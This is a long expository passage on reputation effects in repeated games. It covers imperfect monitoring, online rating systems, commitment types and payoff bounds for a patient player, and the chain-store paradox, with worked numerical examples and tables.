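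Patience can help a firm that faces one-time customers if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain this using an observation that James Mirrlees made in 1974. Suppose customers see a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 if the firm works and on −1 if it shirks. If they punish scores below −1, the firm can earn at most about 1.95, and δ must be at least 0.69. If they punish only scores below −3, the maximum rises to about 1.999, but δ must be at least 0.98. Very low scores are almost conclusive evidence of shirking, but they are so rare that punishing them deters only a patient firm. With a finite number of outcomes, the evidence can be only so conclusive.

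### Checking more often

A firm can also count as patient because its periods are short, but a shorter period also contains less information. Fudenberg and Levine studied what happens when players observe a continuous process at ever shorter intervals and choose their actions again each time.

Suppose complaints arrive at random, 0.1 a day on average if the restaurant works and 0.9 a day if it shirks. In a very short period a complaint is unlikely either way, but it is still nine times as likely if the restaurant shirks. The highest payoff therefore approaches 1.875 as periods shrink.

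Now suppose customers see praise instead, which arrives 0.9 times a day if the restaurant works and 0.1 times a day if it shirks. The only evidence of shirking is a lack of praise. With one-day periods, the probability of no praise is 0.41 after H and 0.90 after L, and the restaurant can earn about 1.18. With half-day periods, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.95, and it can earn only 1. More frequent checking destroys the incentive to work because the restaurant needs a separate incentive in every period, and half a day without praise is only weak evidence of shirking.

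Other businesses might have a running total, such as revenue, that fluctuates continuously. If effort changes only the average rate at which the total grows, the highest payoff again falls to 1. In a short period, the random fluctuations are much larger than the effect of effort. If customers punished only extreme results, punishment would be too rare to deter shirking. Faingold and Sannikov had found the same drop in a game played in continuous time.

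The result changes if effort affects how much the total fluctuates. With the firm's payoffs, Fudenberg and Levine's conditions for very short periods are as follows:

| What customers observe | Highest payoff |
|---|---|
| Complaints, more frequent after L | Above 1 if they are more than twice as frequent, but below 2 |
| Praise, more frequent after H | 1 |
| A total whose average growth depends on effort | 1 |
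| A total that fluctuates more after L | As close to 2 as desired |
| A total that fluctuates more after H | Above 1 if H more than doubles its standard deviation, but below 2 |

In the fourth case, even slightly larger fluctuations after L are enough, because customers can punish extreme results in either direction. In the last case, they have to punish ordinary results instead.

Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, studied a product-choice game in which one-time customers receive noisy signals about the firm's effort after a random delay. The firm's highest payoff depends on how these delays are distributed, and a sufficiently patient firm can attain it exactly.

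### How many ratings should a website show?

Online marketplaces can decide how much of a seller's history buyers see. Dellarocas analysed a simplified version of eBay's feedback system. In each period, a seller auctions one item, collects the money and then decides whether to make an effort, which costs c. The item turns out bad with probability α if he does and with a higher probability β if he doesn't. A bad item is worth nothing to the buyer. After each sale, the buyer leaves a positive or negative rating, and the site shows roughly how many of the last N ratings were negative.

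If buyers value good items enough relative to c, the seller's highest average payoff is what he would earn by credibly promising constant effort, minus

αc/(β − α).

The formula for this loss is the same as the restaurant's, but with bad outcomes in place of good ones. The loss doesn't depend on N. Dellarocas used Fudenberg and Levine's linear programme to show that publishing the full history of ratings could not reduce it. A site that shows only the latest rating can therefore encourage effort as well as one that shows them all.

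Suppose a good item is worth 3 to the bidder who sets the price, effort costs 1, δ is 0.9, and items turn out bad with probability 0.1 after effort and 0.9 without it. If the site shows one rating, buyers pay 2.70 when it is positive and 1.31 when it is negative, because they expect a seller with a negative rating to make an effort only 42 per cent of the time. Skipping the effort saves the seller 1 today but makes the lower price 80 percentage points more likely tomorrow, for an expected cost that is also 1 (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.39). A seller who starts with a positive rating averages 1.575, compared with 1.70 if he could commit to constant effort. If the site shows more ratings, each negative one lowers the price by less but for longer.

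The one-rating system relies on the seller's indifference, so it is open to Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris's objection to equilibria with short memories. If his cost of effort varied slightly and only he knew it, buyers would ignore the rating and he would stop working. A site could avoid this problem by permanently marking some sellers as untrustworthy after a bad rating. If it marked them slightly more often than necessary, unmarked sellers would strictly prefer to work, and marked sellers would strictly prefer not to.

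A permanent mark or a negative rating is useless, however, if sellers can return under a new name with a clean record. Dellarocas solves this by giving every newcomer the worst possible record, which costs honest sellers some income at the start. That cost is proportional to N, the number of ratings shown, so here showing only the latest rating is strictly better than showing more.

He also found that a site should count missing ratings as positive. If only half of dissatisfied buyers leave a rating, negative ratings become half as common whether or not the seller makes an effort. The ratio between the two rates stays the same, and so does the seller's highest payoff, although buyers must value good items more for the system to work. Mistaken ratings do more damage because they change the ratio. In the example, if a tenth of buyers gave the wrong rating, the loss would rise from 0.125 to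 about 0.28.

Resnick and Zeckhauser collected a sample of 36,233 eBay transactions in which fewer than 1 per cent of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. Some researchers took this as a sign that the system was working badly, perhaps because buyers feared retaliation. Dellarocas argued that the system could be working well, since his model predicted 0.98 per cent negative ratings. But he got that figure by assuming that 1 per cent of honest transactions go wrong, which he thought reasonable but had not measured, so the data fit his explanation but don't rule out the other one.

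A study of rental hosts gives more direct evidence that sellers work for the sake of future business. Belletti, Pronkina and Rossi (2024), in *Rating Systems and the End-Game Effect*, studied hosts who left a platform because of a new regulation. In the hosts' last periods on the platform, their ratings for things they controlled, such as cleanliness and communication, fell relative to their ratings for location.

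The published version of Dellarocas's paper, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, shows that the results hold approximately for competing sellers when there are many buyers. Both versions assume that everyone knows the seller's costs and abilities. A longer history may be useful when buyers also need to learn what kind of seller they face.

A platform may benefit from inaccurate ratings. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), a platform that earns commissions can make more money by making good and bad sellers harder to tell apart. If its fees are high, it can only do this to a limited extent, because good sellers would otherwise leave. The paper uses an evolutionary model, not a repeated game between one patient seller and one-time buyers.

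### Keeping some feedback secret

All the limits above assume that the firm and its customers see the same outcomes. A mediator who sees more than they do could sometimes do better. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that hiding performance signals from patient players gains them little. In games with finitely many actions, it reduces the loss by at most a factor that grows with the square root of −log(1 − δ), while the loss itself disappears as δ approaches 1. But their result doesn't cover one-time customers, because it assumes that all players have the same discount factor. It relies on patient players' ability to shift future payoffs among themselves, and Sugaya and Wolitzky note that earlier papers found large gains from secrecy where this was impossible.

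*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) has a patient player who faces one-time opponents, but it is about honesty rather than effort. The seller sees each product's quality, which is random, and decides what to tell the buyer.

In *Mediated Repeated Moral Hazard* (Vong, 2024), a manager supervises a worker who serves a sequence of one-time clients and whose effort is hidden. Suspending the worker after poor results motivates her but loses valuable work. The manager can suspend her less often by sometimes secretly asking her, after good results, to make less effort and promising not to punish her for the outcome. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) finds that such secret arrangements are best early in the relationship and eventually give way to public communication.

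The same idea would help the restaurant. Suppose a mediator everyone trusts secretly lets it shirk in 49 per cent of periods, chosen at random, and tells customers to disregard the outcomes of those periods. Customers still expect H with probability 0.51, so they buy h. Permission to shirk rewards the restaurant for good results, and one-time customers would never knowingly give it that reward. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the restaurant earns 3 when it has permission to shirk and 1.875, after the expected fine, when it doesn't. If it is patient enough, it averages about 2.43, more than it could earn without a mediator even if customers saw its effort perfectly.

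## The same games with a small doubt about the patient player

So far, customers have known what the firm wants. Now suppose that, in the product-choice game without noise, they believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a commitment type that always plays H. If the normal firm is patient, this small doubt rules out most of its equilibrium payoffs between 1 and 2.

Permanent Ll, for example, is no longer an equilibrium. If the normal firm always played L, only the commitment type would ever play H, so a single period of H would convince customers that the firm was the commitment type. They would then buy h for as long as H continued. By playing H throughout, the normal firm would get 0 in the first period and 2 in every later one, for a discounted average of 2δ. If δ is above 1/2, this is more than the 1 it would get from permanent Ll.

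### At most six sceptical customers

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that every equilibrium with a payoff well below 2 fails in a similar way. Finding the equilibria is hard, so they instead calculated how much the normal firm could get in any equilibrium by playing H in every period.

Let μ be the probability that today's customer gives to the commitment type, and let π be the total probability with which he expects H. This total includes the commitment type, which is certain to play H, and the normal type, which may play H too. If the firm does play H, Bayes' rule gives the next customer's belief in the commitment type:

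new belief = μ/π.

Since π is at most 1, this belief never falls while the firm keeps playing H. Today's customer refuses h only if π is 1/2 or less, and then the belief at least doubles. Starting from 1 per cent, six doublings take it to 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it above 100 per cent, which is impossible. So however the normal firm is supposed to behave, at most six customers can refuse h if the firm always plays H.

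The firm gets 0 from each of those six and 2 from everyone else. Its average payoff is lowest if the six come first. It is then 2δ⁶, which is about 1.88 when δ is 0.99 and 1.99 when δ is 0.999. The firm must earn at least this much in any Nash equilibrium.

Without further assumptions, this floor cannot be raised. Suppose that in each of the first six periods, the normal firm mixes so that customers expect H with a total probability of exactly 1/2. Customers are then indifferent between h and l, and they buy l. If the firm plays H in all six periods, both types play H from then on and customers buy h. If it plays L in any of them, customers know that it is normal, and play moves to a complete-information equilibrium that compensates the firm for what it gave up. At δ = 0.99, this equilibrium must give the firm 1.892 if it first plays L in the first period and 1.990 if it first does so in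 the sixth. Both numbers lie between 1 and 2, so such equilibria exist. The normal firm is indifferent between H and L in all six periods, and its payoff is exactly 2δ⁶.

The firm does better in pure-strategy equilibria, where Mailath shows that it gets at least 2δ, or 1.98 at δ = 0.99. When the normal firm doesn't randomise, customers conclude that they are facing the commitment type after the first H they didn't expect, so at most one of them refuses h.

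For this result, it is enough that customers come to expect H, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. The firm need not play H all the time, and customers need not become convinced that it is committed. In the grim-trigger equilibrium, both types play H in every period, so customers learn nothing about the firm's type and their belief in the commitment type stays at 1 per cent. Wolitzky adds that the result doesn't require equilibrium. It is enough that customers best-respond to some strategy the normal firm might use, and that the firm best-responds to customers who do so.

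### The general bound and the order of limits

The same argument works for any action a in any finite stage game with simultaneous moves. Because player 2 has finitely many actions, there is some probability q below 1 such that he best-responds to a whenever he expects it with a probability above q. If player 1 always plays a, each period in which he expects it with probability q or less multiplies the belief in the commitment type by at least 1/q. The number of such periods is therefore at most

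log(prior)/log(q).

In the product-choice game, q is 1/2 and this gives 6.6, so six periods. If K is the number rounded down, player 1's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least

δᴷ × u* + (1 − δᴷ) × u-min,

where u* is her payoff from a when her opponent best-responds to it in the way that is worst for her, and u-min is the least that a can ever give her. Manea states the bound in this form. If a is the pure action she would most like to commit to, the floor approaches her pure Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

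A smaller prior probability allows more sceptical customers. Here are the lowest equilibrium payoffs in the product-choice game for three priors:

| Prior probability of the commitment type | Most customers who can refuse h | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| 1 in a billion | 29 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

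The firm can always get 1 by playing L, so no entry is below 1. At δ = 0.999, making the commitment type ten million times less likely lowers the entry by only about 0.05, because the belief that the firm is that type doubles with each sceptical customer. Wolitzky notes that the prior can therefore be much smaller than 1 − δ and still have an effect.

But the prior cannot be arbitrarily small. At δ = 0.9, a prior of one in a million leaves the whole range of payoffs from 1 to 2 intact. Low payoffs return at any fixed δ once the prior is small enough, though they disappear if the prior is held fixed and the firm becomes patient enough.

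### Types made to order

Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 article contains a result that seems to make all such exercises pointless. In its setting, long-run players play a simultaneous-move game a large but finite number of times. The result starts with any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than some static equilibrium. It then assumes that each player has a small chance of being a commitment type designed for those payoffs. This type plays its part in producing them and switches to the static equilibrium after any deviation.

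Normal players will copy this type until shortly before the end. A player who deviates gets the static payoff from then on. If the player conforms, there is some chance that all the others are commitment types and will keep conforming through the last period. With enough periods left, that chance is worth more than the gain from deviating. An analyst who can choose the commitment type can therefore justify almost any payoff.

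Similarly, suppose one-time customers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the firm is a type that always alternates between H and L, starting with H, and a 90 per cent chance that it is normal. In one equilibrium, the normal firm alternates too, customers buy h and l in turn, and the firm earns about 1.5.

If customers also give a probability of 0.1 per cent to a firm that always plays H, the normal firm can play H in the second period, when customers expect both the normal and the alternating firm to play L. Customers then conclude that it always plays H. They might expect some other pattern of behaviour, but at most nine of them can choose not to play h against a firm that keeps playing H. At δ = 0.999, the normal firm gets at least 1.98 in every equilibrium, even though customers initially thought the alternating type a hundred times more likely than the type that always plays H.

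This works because the calculation uses only the prior probability of the type that the firm imitates. Mailath and Samuelson emphasise that customers may give large probabilities to any number of other types, including quite crazy ones. More elaborate commitment types would not raise the lower bound on the firm's payoff, as long as each opponent plays only once.

Wolitzky answers the objection by arguing that a set of types tailored to one payoff is unusual. If customers consider a wide range of types, it will include the one that always plays the Stackelberg action, and the floor applies. This seems right for a very patient firm, which only needs customers to give that type a tiny probability. The argument doesn't help if customers rule the type out altogether. Mailath points out that if they think the firm is either normal or a type that always plays L, the equilibrium payoffs hardly change.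 He thinks customers would naturally give the Stackelberg type some probability in some settings but not all, and he would like a model that explains where the types come from.

### Imitating a firm that mixes

The firm would earn more than 2 if customers believed it was a type that plays H slightly more than half the time, but the doubling argument doesn't cover this case. A firm that imitates such a type must sometimes play L, and a customer who sees L may then think the type is less likely, even though the firm is imitating it perfectly.

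Fudenberg and Levine dealt with this problem in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). They used the fact that the belief in a type rises on average while the firm behaves like that type, although it can fall in any one period. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter proof based on relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone forecasts. If the true probability of H is p and a customer thinks it is r, his error is

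p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This is zero if his forecast is correct and positive otherwise. The proof has three steps:

- Suppose customers give the imitated type a prior probability μ. The probability they give to any sequence of actions is then at least μ times its true probability when the firm imitates that type. It follows that their error in forecasting the whole sequence is at most −ln μ, however long the sequence is.
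- The error for a sequence equals the sum of the expected errors in its separate periods. The expected errors in all periods together are therefore also at most −ln μ.
- A customer refuses h only if he expects H with probability 1/2 or less, and his error is then at least some fixed amount. Dividing −ln μ by that amount gives a limit on the expected number of refusals.

With a prior of 1 per cent, −ln μ is 4.6. For the type that always plays H, a customer who expects H half the time has an error of ln 2, or 0.69, so the limit is 6.6, the same number as before. A type that plays H two-thirds of the time is harder to tell from an even mixture. The error is only 0.057, so the limit is 81. Each refusal costs the firm 2, which gives these floors:

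| Type that the firm imitates | Payoff once customers buy h | Expected refusals, at most | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 | Floor at δ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H always | 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| H with probability 2/3 | 2.33 | 81 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| H with probability 0.51 | 2.49 | about 23,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 |

In each row, customers give that row's type a probability of 1 per cent. The firm must be more patient to benefit from a more profitable type. If customers give positive probability to types that mix ever closer to one half, the floor approaches the mixed Stackelberg payoff of 2.5 as δ approaches 1.

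The proof that the firm can earn at most 2 under complete information treats the game after each period as a copy of the original. When customers are unsure of the firm's type, the later game is different because their beliefs have changed. Customers also do not have to punish every L, because the type they think the firm might be sometimes plays L too.

Fudenberg and Levine also found an upper bound. For almost all payoffs, if what customers see is informative enough to reveal player 1's mixed action in the long run, the most she can get also approaches the mixed Stackelberg payoff. Customers give the normal type positive probability too, so they cannot be wrong for long about what it does. If they forecast its play correctly and best-respond, the firm can get at most 2.5.

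Fudenberg and colleagues observed that in the shop that profits from warranties, a patient seller's payoff could be close to 3 instead of 2 if customers suspect she is committed to supplying sound appliances at random half the time. The committed type should actually supply them slightly more than half the time, because a customer who expects exactly one half is indifferent and might stay away. With a type that supplies them 51 per cent of the time, the seller's minimum payoff approaches 2.98 as she becomes more patient.

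### Noise lowers the range but not the limit of the floor

The restaurant whose meals are good with probability 0.9 after H and 0.1 after L can earn at most 1.875 under complete information. If its customers initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the type that always plays H, a patient restaurant earns close to 2 in every equilibrium.

Gossner's proof applies almost unchanged. Customers now forecast meals instead of actions. If the restaurant always works, 90 per cent of meals are good, but a customer who expects H half the time expects only 50 per cent to be good. His error is 0.37, so the expected number of refusals is at most 12.5, about twice as many as without noise. The floor is 1.75 at δ = 0.99 and 1.975 at δ = 0.999. It exceeds 1.875, the top of the complete-information range, once δ is above about 0.995.

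The improvement is larger when meals are less informative, because noise lowers the top of the complete-information range by more than it lowers the floor at any given δ. Mailath and Samuelson consider a restaurant whose meals are good with probability 2/3 after H and 1/3 after L. Under complete information, customers never trust the restaurant, and it gets 1 however patient it is. With a 1 per cent doubt, as many as 81 customers may refuse h on average, but the floor is still 1.84 at δ = 0.999.

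The floor from mixed types also keeps its limit of 2.5, because customers can infer how often the restaurant works from the long-run share of good meals. If it works two-thirds of the time, 63.3 per cent of meals are good, compared with 50 per cent if it works half the time. Customers take longer to tell these apart when they see only meals, so the upper bound on refusals rises from 81 to 128, but these refusals have little effect on the average payoff of a sufficiently patient restaurant.

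### The ranges and the floors side by side

The next table compares the complete-information ranges with the floors that a very patient player approaches. The pure-type floor applies when her opponents give positive probability to the best pure commitment type. The mixed-type floor also requires them to give positive probability to mixed types arbitrarily close to the best mixture.

| Game | Range under complete information | Pure-type floor | Mixed-type floor |
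|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous prisoner's dilemma | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Game in which player 1 helps to punish herself | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product-choice game | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Shop that lives on warranties | 0 to 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Product-choice game with noise (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) | 1 to 1.875 | 2 | 2.5 |

In two of these games, adding a pure commitment type leaves only the highest payoff in the range. Fudenberg and colleagues thought such results gave some support to their idea that the solution might be the long-run player's favourite equilibrium. Li and Pei say that, in general, adding a pure type under perfect monitoring leaves only the payoffs between the pure Stackelberg payoff and v-high. When these two are equal, only v-high remains.

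In the warranty shop they are far apart. If customers think the seller may be committed to supplying sound appliances, and she always does, they will eventually buy without the warranty. That gives her 0, and she could never get less than that anyway.

Nearly the whole range of payoffs survives in that game. If everyone plays the static equilibrium DR in every period, she gets 0, as before. In another equilibrium, the normal seller supplies a shoddy appliance on the first day, when the customer stays away. This proves that she is not the commitment type, and the players continue with the complete-information equilibrium worth 2. She averages 2δ, so she benefits from destroying her reputation for reliability as soon as she can. A public draw between the two equilibria can give her any expected payoff in between.

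A commitment type can single out the highest payoff in the patient player's range, raise her payoff above that range, or leave the range almost unchanged, depending on what her opponents would do if they believed they faced that type. In the warranty shop, a type that always supplies sound appliances doesn't help her, but one that supplies them 51 per cent of the time lets her earn more than she could in any equilibrium under complete information.

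### The payoff is settled but the behaviour is not

In the product-choice game with perfect monitoring and a type that always plays H, a very patient firm must earn close to 2. Li and Pei show that it can do so without playing H nearly all the time. They measure how often the firm plays H by giving each period its discounted weight, and they find that any frequency from 1/3 to 1 is possible.

The lower limit takes only a few lines to derive. Let f be the share of discounted time in which the firm plays H, and x the share in which customers buy h. Permanent Ll would give the firm 1. Each sale of h adds 2 to that and each period of effort subtracts 1, so its average payoff is 1 + 2x − f. Imitating the commitment type is worth about 2, so in equilibrium

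1 + 2x − f ≥ 2, or 2x ≥ 1 + f.

Customers buy h only if they expect H with probability at least 1/2. The firm must therefore work at least half the time when they buy h, so x can be at most 2f. Then 4f ≥ 1 + f, which means f is at least 1/3.

The firm can get as close to this limit as it likes. It can play L in the first period, which reveals that it is normal, and then follow a complete-information equilibrium in which it plays H and L with equal probability while customers buy h. After each L against h, customers buy l for about one period before returning to h. On average, Hh, Lh and Ll each occur in a third of periods, with payoffs of 2, 3 and 1, so the firm averages 2, the same as from constant effort.

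Customers are worse off in this equilibrium. They get 3 in every period if the firm always works, but an average of only 4/3 if it works a third of the time.

Li and Pei suggest that a government could raise the minimum frequency of H by making customers more demanding. If it pays each buyer of l a subsidy of 0.5, customers need to expect H with probability 3/4 before they buy h. The firm must then play H at least 60 per cent of the time, because it still has to sell h often enough to earn 2. A tax on h has the same effect. But if there is a third product of intermediate quality that earns the firm a good profit, subsidising that product can make the firm work less.

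These predictions should be easier to test than predictions about payoffs, since researchers can often see what a firm does but not what it earns. A single firm's record would not be enough, because the limits apply to the average over all possible histories in an equilibrium, and one history can differ from that average. Li and Pei propose looking at a chain with branches in many separate markets, where customers know only their local branch. Their results allow any finite number of pure commitment types, but no mixed ones. A firm that plays L proves that it isn't the type that always plays H, but no action can prove that it isn't a type that mixes.

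### Reputations that wear out

The floors concern the firm's average payoff from the start of the game. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2002, published as an article in 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson studied what happens much later. They assumed that customers observe the firm's actions only noisily, that every outcome is possible after every action, and that the outcomes are informative enough to identify the firm's behaviour in the long run. Under these assumptions, in any Nash equilibrium, customers who face a normal firm become certain in the limit that it is normal, and play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the complete-information game.

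The reason is simplest when everyone's behaviour depends only on customers' current belief about the firm. Suppose the normal restaurant were certain to work in some period. Both types would then behave alike, so neither a good meal nor a bad one would change the belief. Future customers would treat the restaurant the same after either, so the normal restaurant would have no reason to work. It must therefore shirk with some probability in every period, which makes its meals slightly worse on average than the commitment type's, and over time customers notice the difference.

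Cripps and colleagues proved the result without this restriction. If customers never learned the truth, they would eventually have to believe that the two types behave alike. They would then expect H and buy h for a long time, whatever today's meal was like. The restaurant would see that it would lose almost nothing by shirking, so it would shirk, which contradicts what customers believe.

Perfect monitoring prevents this gradual decline. A single L then proves that the firm is normal, so the firm loses a lot from even one lapse, and both types can play H forever. The decline can also be avoided under noisy monitoring. If the commitment type plays H and L with equal probability, customers are always indifferent, and Mailath notes that the normal type can do the same forever without revealing its type.

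The two results don't conflict, because periods in the distant future have almost no weight in the firm's payoff. At δ = 0.999, all the periods after 10,000 together carry less than 1/20,000 of the total weight. In the example where meals are good with probability 2/3 or 1/3, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient restaurant's average payoff is above 1.75, even though it almost certainly ends up playing Ll forever. Customers stop trusting the restaurant only after the periods that make up most of that average.

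The later periods matter to the customers in them, to a government that cares about those customers, and to a researcher who studies a market without knowing how long it has existed. For all of them, the complete-information range may be a better guide than the reputation floor.

Customers may also learn about the firm from outside news, such as an article about its owners. Mailath and Samuelson report a result by Ju Hu for the case where customers see every action perfectly but also receive a noisy report each period on whether the firm is normal. A reputation can survive these reports, even though a patient firm earns most of its payoff after customers have read many of them. Unexpected effort still at least doubles the belief in the commitment type, which can offset a run of unfavourable reports.

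If each report is right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient firm still gets at least about 1.77. At 70 per cent the lower bound from this argument is barely above 1, and with more accurate reports it is no higher than what the firm could get by always playing L.

Reputations can last if the doubt about the firm keeps coming back, for example because the restaurant occasionally changes hands and customers can't see when. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) for a firm whose type is redrawn from the original odds with a small fixed probability in each period. At any later date, the firm's expected payoff from then on has the same floor as at the start of a game whose prior is the original prior multiplied by that probability. If the original prior is 1 per cent and a new draw comes once in 10,000 periods on average, the prior to use is one in a million. With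 p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.999, the restaurant's floor is about 1.92 at every date, which is more than it could earn if customers were sure it was normal.

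## A chain store facing entrants

The firms in the earlier games want customers to trust them, while an established chain store may want potential rivals to fear a price war if they open a shop nearby. But a price war costs the store money too, and once a rival has arrived, the store would rather share the market. The first models of reputation effects grew out of this problem.

### The entry game

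In each period a new rival decides whether to enter the store's market. If he enters, the store either fights him by cutting prices or accommodates him. Wolitzky uses these payoffs, with the store's first:

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Store fights | −1, −1 | a, 0 |
| Store accommodates | 0, b | a, 0 |

Both a and b are positive. The two cells on the right are equal because the store has nothing to respond to when nobody enters. If the players met only once, the store would accommodate a rival who entered. The rival would foresee this and enter, so the store would get 0 and the rival would get b.

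With an infinite sequence of rivals and complete information, a patient store can earn anything from 0 to a. It never gets less than 0, because it can accommodate everyone, and no outcome pays it more than a. The store earns 0 if every rival expects it to accommodate him whatever it has done before. Every rival then enters, and fighting would lower the store's payoff by 1 without deterring anybody.

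The store earns *a* if the players use the following strategies. As long as the store has never accommodated a rival, rivals stay out, and the store would fight any that entered. Once it has accommodated one, all later rivals enter and it accommodates them all.

Suppose a rival enters anyway. If the store fights, it loses 1 today and earns a in every later period, for an average of −(1 − δ) + δa. If it accommodates him, it gets 0 today and 0 from then on. Fighting is at least as good when

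δa ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + a).

For a = 2 the threshold is 1/3, and for a = 9 it is only 1/10, since a more valuable monopoly is worth defending even for a rather impatient store. The rival's profit b doesn't affect the threshold, because he is certain that the store would fight and so stays out however large b is.

The store loses no profit by deterring entry because it never has to carry out its threat, whereas the warranty seller must actually go through periods of punishment to earn her highest payoff. In this game, a price war can break out in equilibrium only if the rival thought the store might accommodate him. He enters only if he believes the probability of a fight is at most b/(1 + b), which is 1/2 when b is 1.

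A public draw between the two equilibria gives the store any expected payoff in between. Play that depends on the date can also give an intermediate payoff. If everyone expects the store to accommodate the first six rivals and fight any later entrant, the first six enter and the rest stay out. With a = 2 and δ = 0.9, the store then averages 1.06.

### The chain-store paradox

The result changes completely if everybody knows which rival is the last. Reinhard Selten pointed this out in 1978 with an example of 20 markets. *The Dominance of Reputation in Continuous Time* (Beck, 2024) reproduces a version in which the store gets 5 in a market nobody enters, 2 in one it shares and 0 in one where it fights. The store earns 40 if it accommodates all 20 rivals. It would earn 85 if it could scare off the last 17 by fighting the first three.

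When the store faces the last rival, it has no later entrants to deter, so it will accommodate him, and he will enter regardless of what happened before. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that backward induction then applies to every earlier market, just as it rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium has entry and accommodation in all 20 markets.

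In another Nash equilibrium, the store would fight any entrant, so nobody enters, but this relies on a threat to fight the last rival that the store would not carry out.

Selten called the result a paradox because he found the logic sound but the predicted behaviour implausible. Wolitzky asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the store has fought the first 100. Backward induction implies that this rival should still enter, although the same reasoning has already wrongly predicted the store's response 100 times.

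Deterrence depends more on whether anyone can identify the last rival than on how many rivals there are. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that is sure to end by a known date from one that has a constant chance of ending after every period. In the first kind of game, a store that faces exactly 1,000 rivals can't deter any of them. For the second kind, suppose a = 2, the store doesn't discount, and the game has an even chance of ending after each period. The store then faces only two rivals on average, but it can deter all of them because a fight costs it 1 and preserves expected later profits of 2.

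### A small chance of a store that always fights

In 1982, separate articles by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts proposed the same solution. They assumed that rivals assign a small probability to the store being tough, a commitment type that fights every entrant. In a long game, entry and accommodation in every market then cannot be an equilibrium, because a single unexpected fight would deter all later rivals. Permanent Ll cannot be an equilibrium in the product-choice game for the same reason.

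We can find what happens instead by working back from the last rival. Let μ be the probability a rival assigns to the store being tough, and let π = b/(1 + b) be the probability of a fight at which he is indifferent between entering and staying out. Only a tough store fights the last rival, so he stays out if μ is above π.

If μ is below π when the second-to-last rival enters, an ordinary store must randomise between fighting and accommodating. If it were certain to fight, a fight would leave the belief at μ and the last rival would enter anyway, so the store would do better to accommodate. If it were certain to accommodate, a fight would prove the store tough and deter the last rival, so an ordinary store would do better to fight. It therefore fights with the probability that makes a fight raise the belief exactly to π, which leaves the last rival indifferent. By Bayes' rule, the total probability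 of a fight is then μ/π. The second-to-last rival stays out if this is above π, that is, if μ is above π².

The same argument works for earlier rivals. When n rivals are left, including the current one, the current rival stays out if μ is above πⁿ. Since πⁿ shrinks as n grows, even a tiny μ deters every rival who comes early enough.

Suppose b is 1, so that π is 1/2, and the initial belief is 10 per cent. This is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so the fourth rival from the end stays out and the third from the end enters. With a = 2 and no discounting, the complete equilibrium is as follows, where the last two rows assume that the store has fought every rival who entered and that somebody entered in each of the preceding rows from the third on:

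| Rivals left | Belief that the store is tough | What the rival does | Chance that an ordinary store would fight him | Total chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | stays out | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | stays out | 7/9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.10 | enters | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | enters half the time | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | enters half the time | 0 | 0.5 |

If the store accommodates a rival, the remaining rivals know it is ordinary and all enter. The rivals in the last two rows are indifferent between entering and staying out, and they enter just often enough to make an ordinary store indifferent between fighting and accommodating. The store loses 1 by fighting but gains an even chance of earning 2 from the next rival.

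With 20 rivals, an ordinary store earns 2 from each of the first 17 and an expected 0 from the last three, for a total of 34. With 1,000 rivals it earns 1,994. The number of rivals in the final group is three in both cases because it depends only on the prior belief and π. Wolitzky gives this number as log(prior)/log(π), which is 3.3 here and has to be rounded down.

With a prior of 1 per cent, the last stretch is six rivals long, and with a prior of one in a million it is 19. The maximum number of customers who can refuse to trust a firm in the product-choice game is the same for each prior, because there too each unexpected act by the patient player at least doubles the belief. The profit from a successful entry, b, was irrelevant under complete information but now matters. If b is 4 instead of 1, a rival will enter even when the chance of a fight is as high as 80 per cent, and a prior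 of 10 per cent protects the store from all but the last ten rivals.

Mailath recounts that, in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, the four economists together applied the idea to a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma between two long-run players. Each player believes there is a small probability that the other is a type that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If the game is long enough, ordinary players cooperate in all but a small fraction of the periods.

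### Deterrence without doubt

When there is no known last period, a store can deter entry even if its rivals know its payoffs exactly, although the 1982 articles can give the impression that deterrence works only when rivals are unsure of the store's motives. Someone who sees an unchallenged monopoly therefore can't conclude that rivals suspect the owner of liking price wars.

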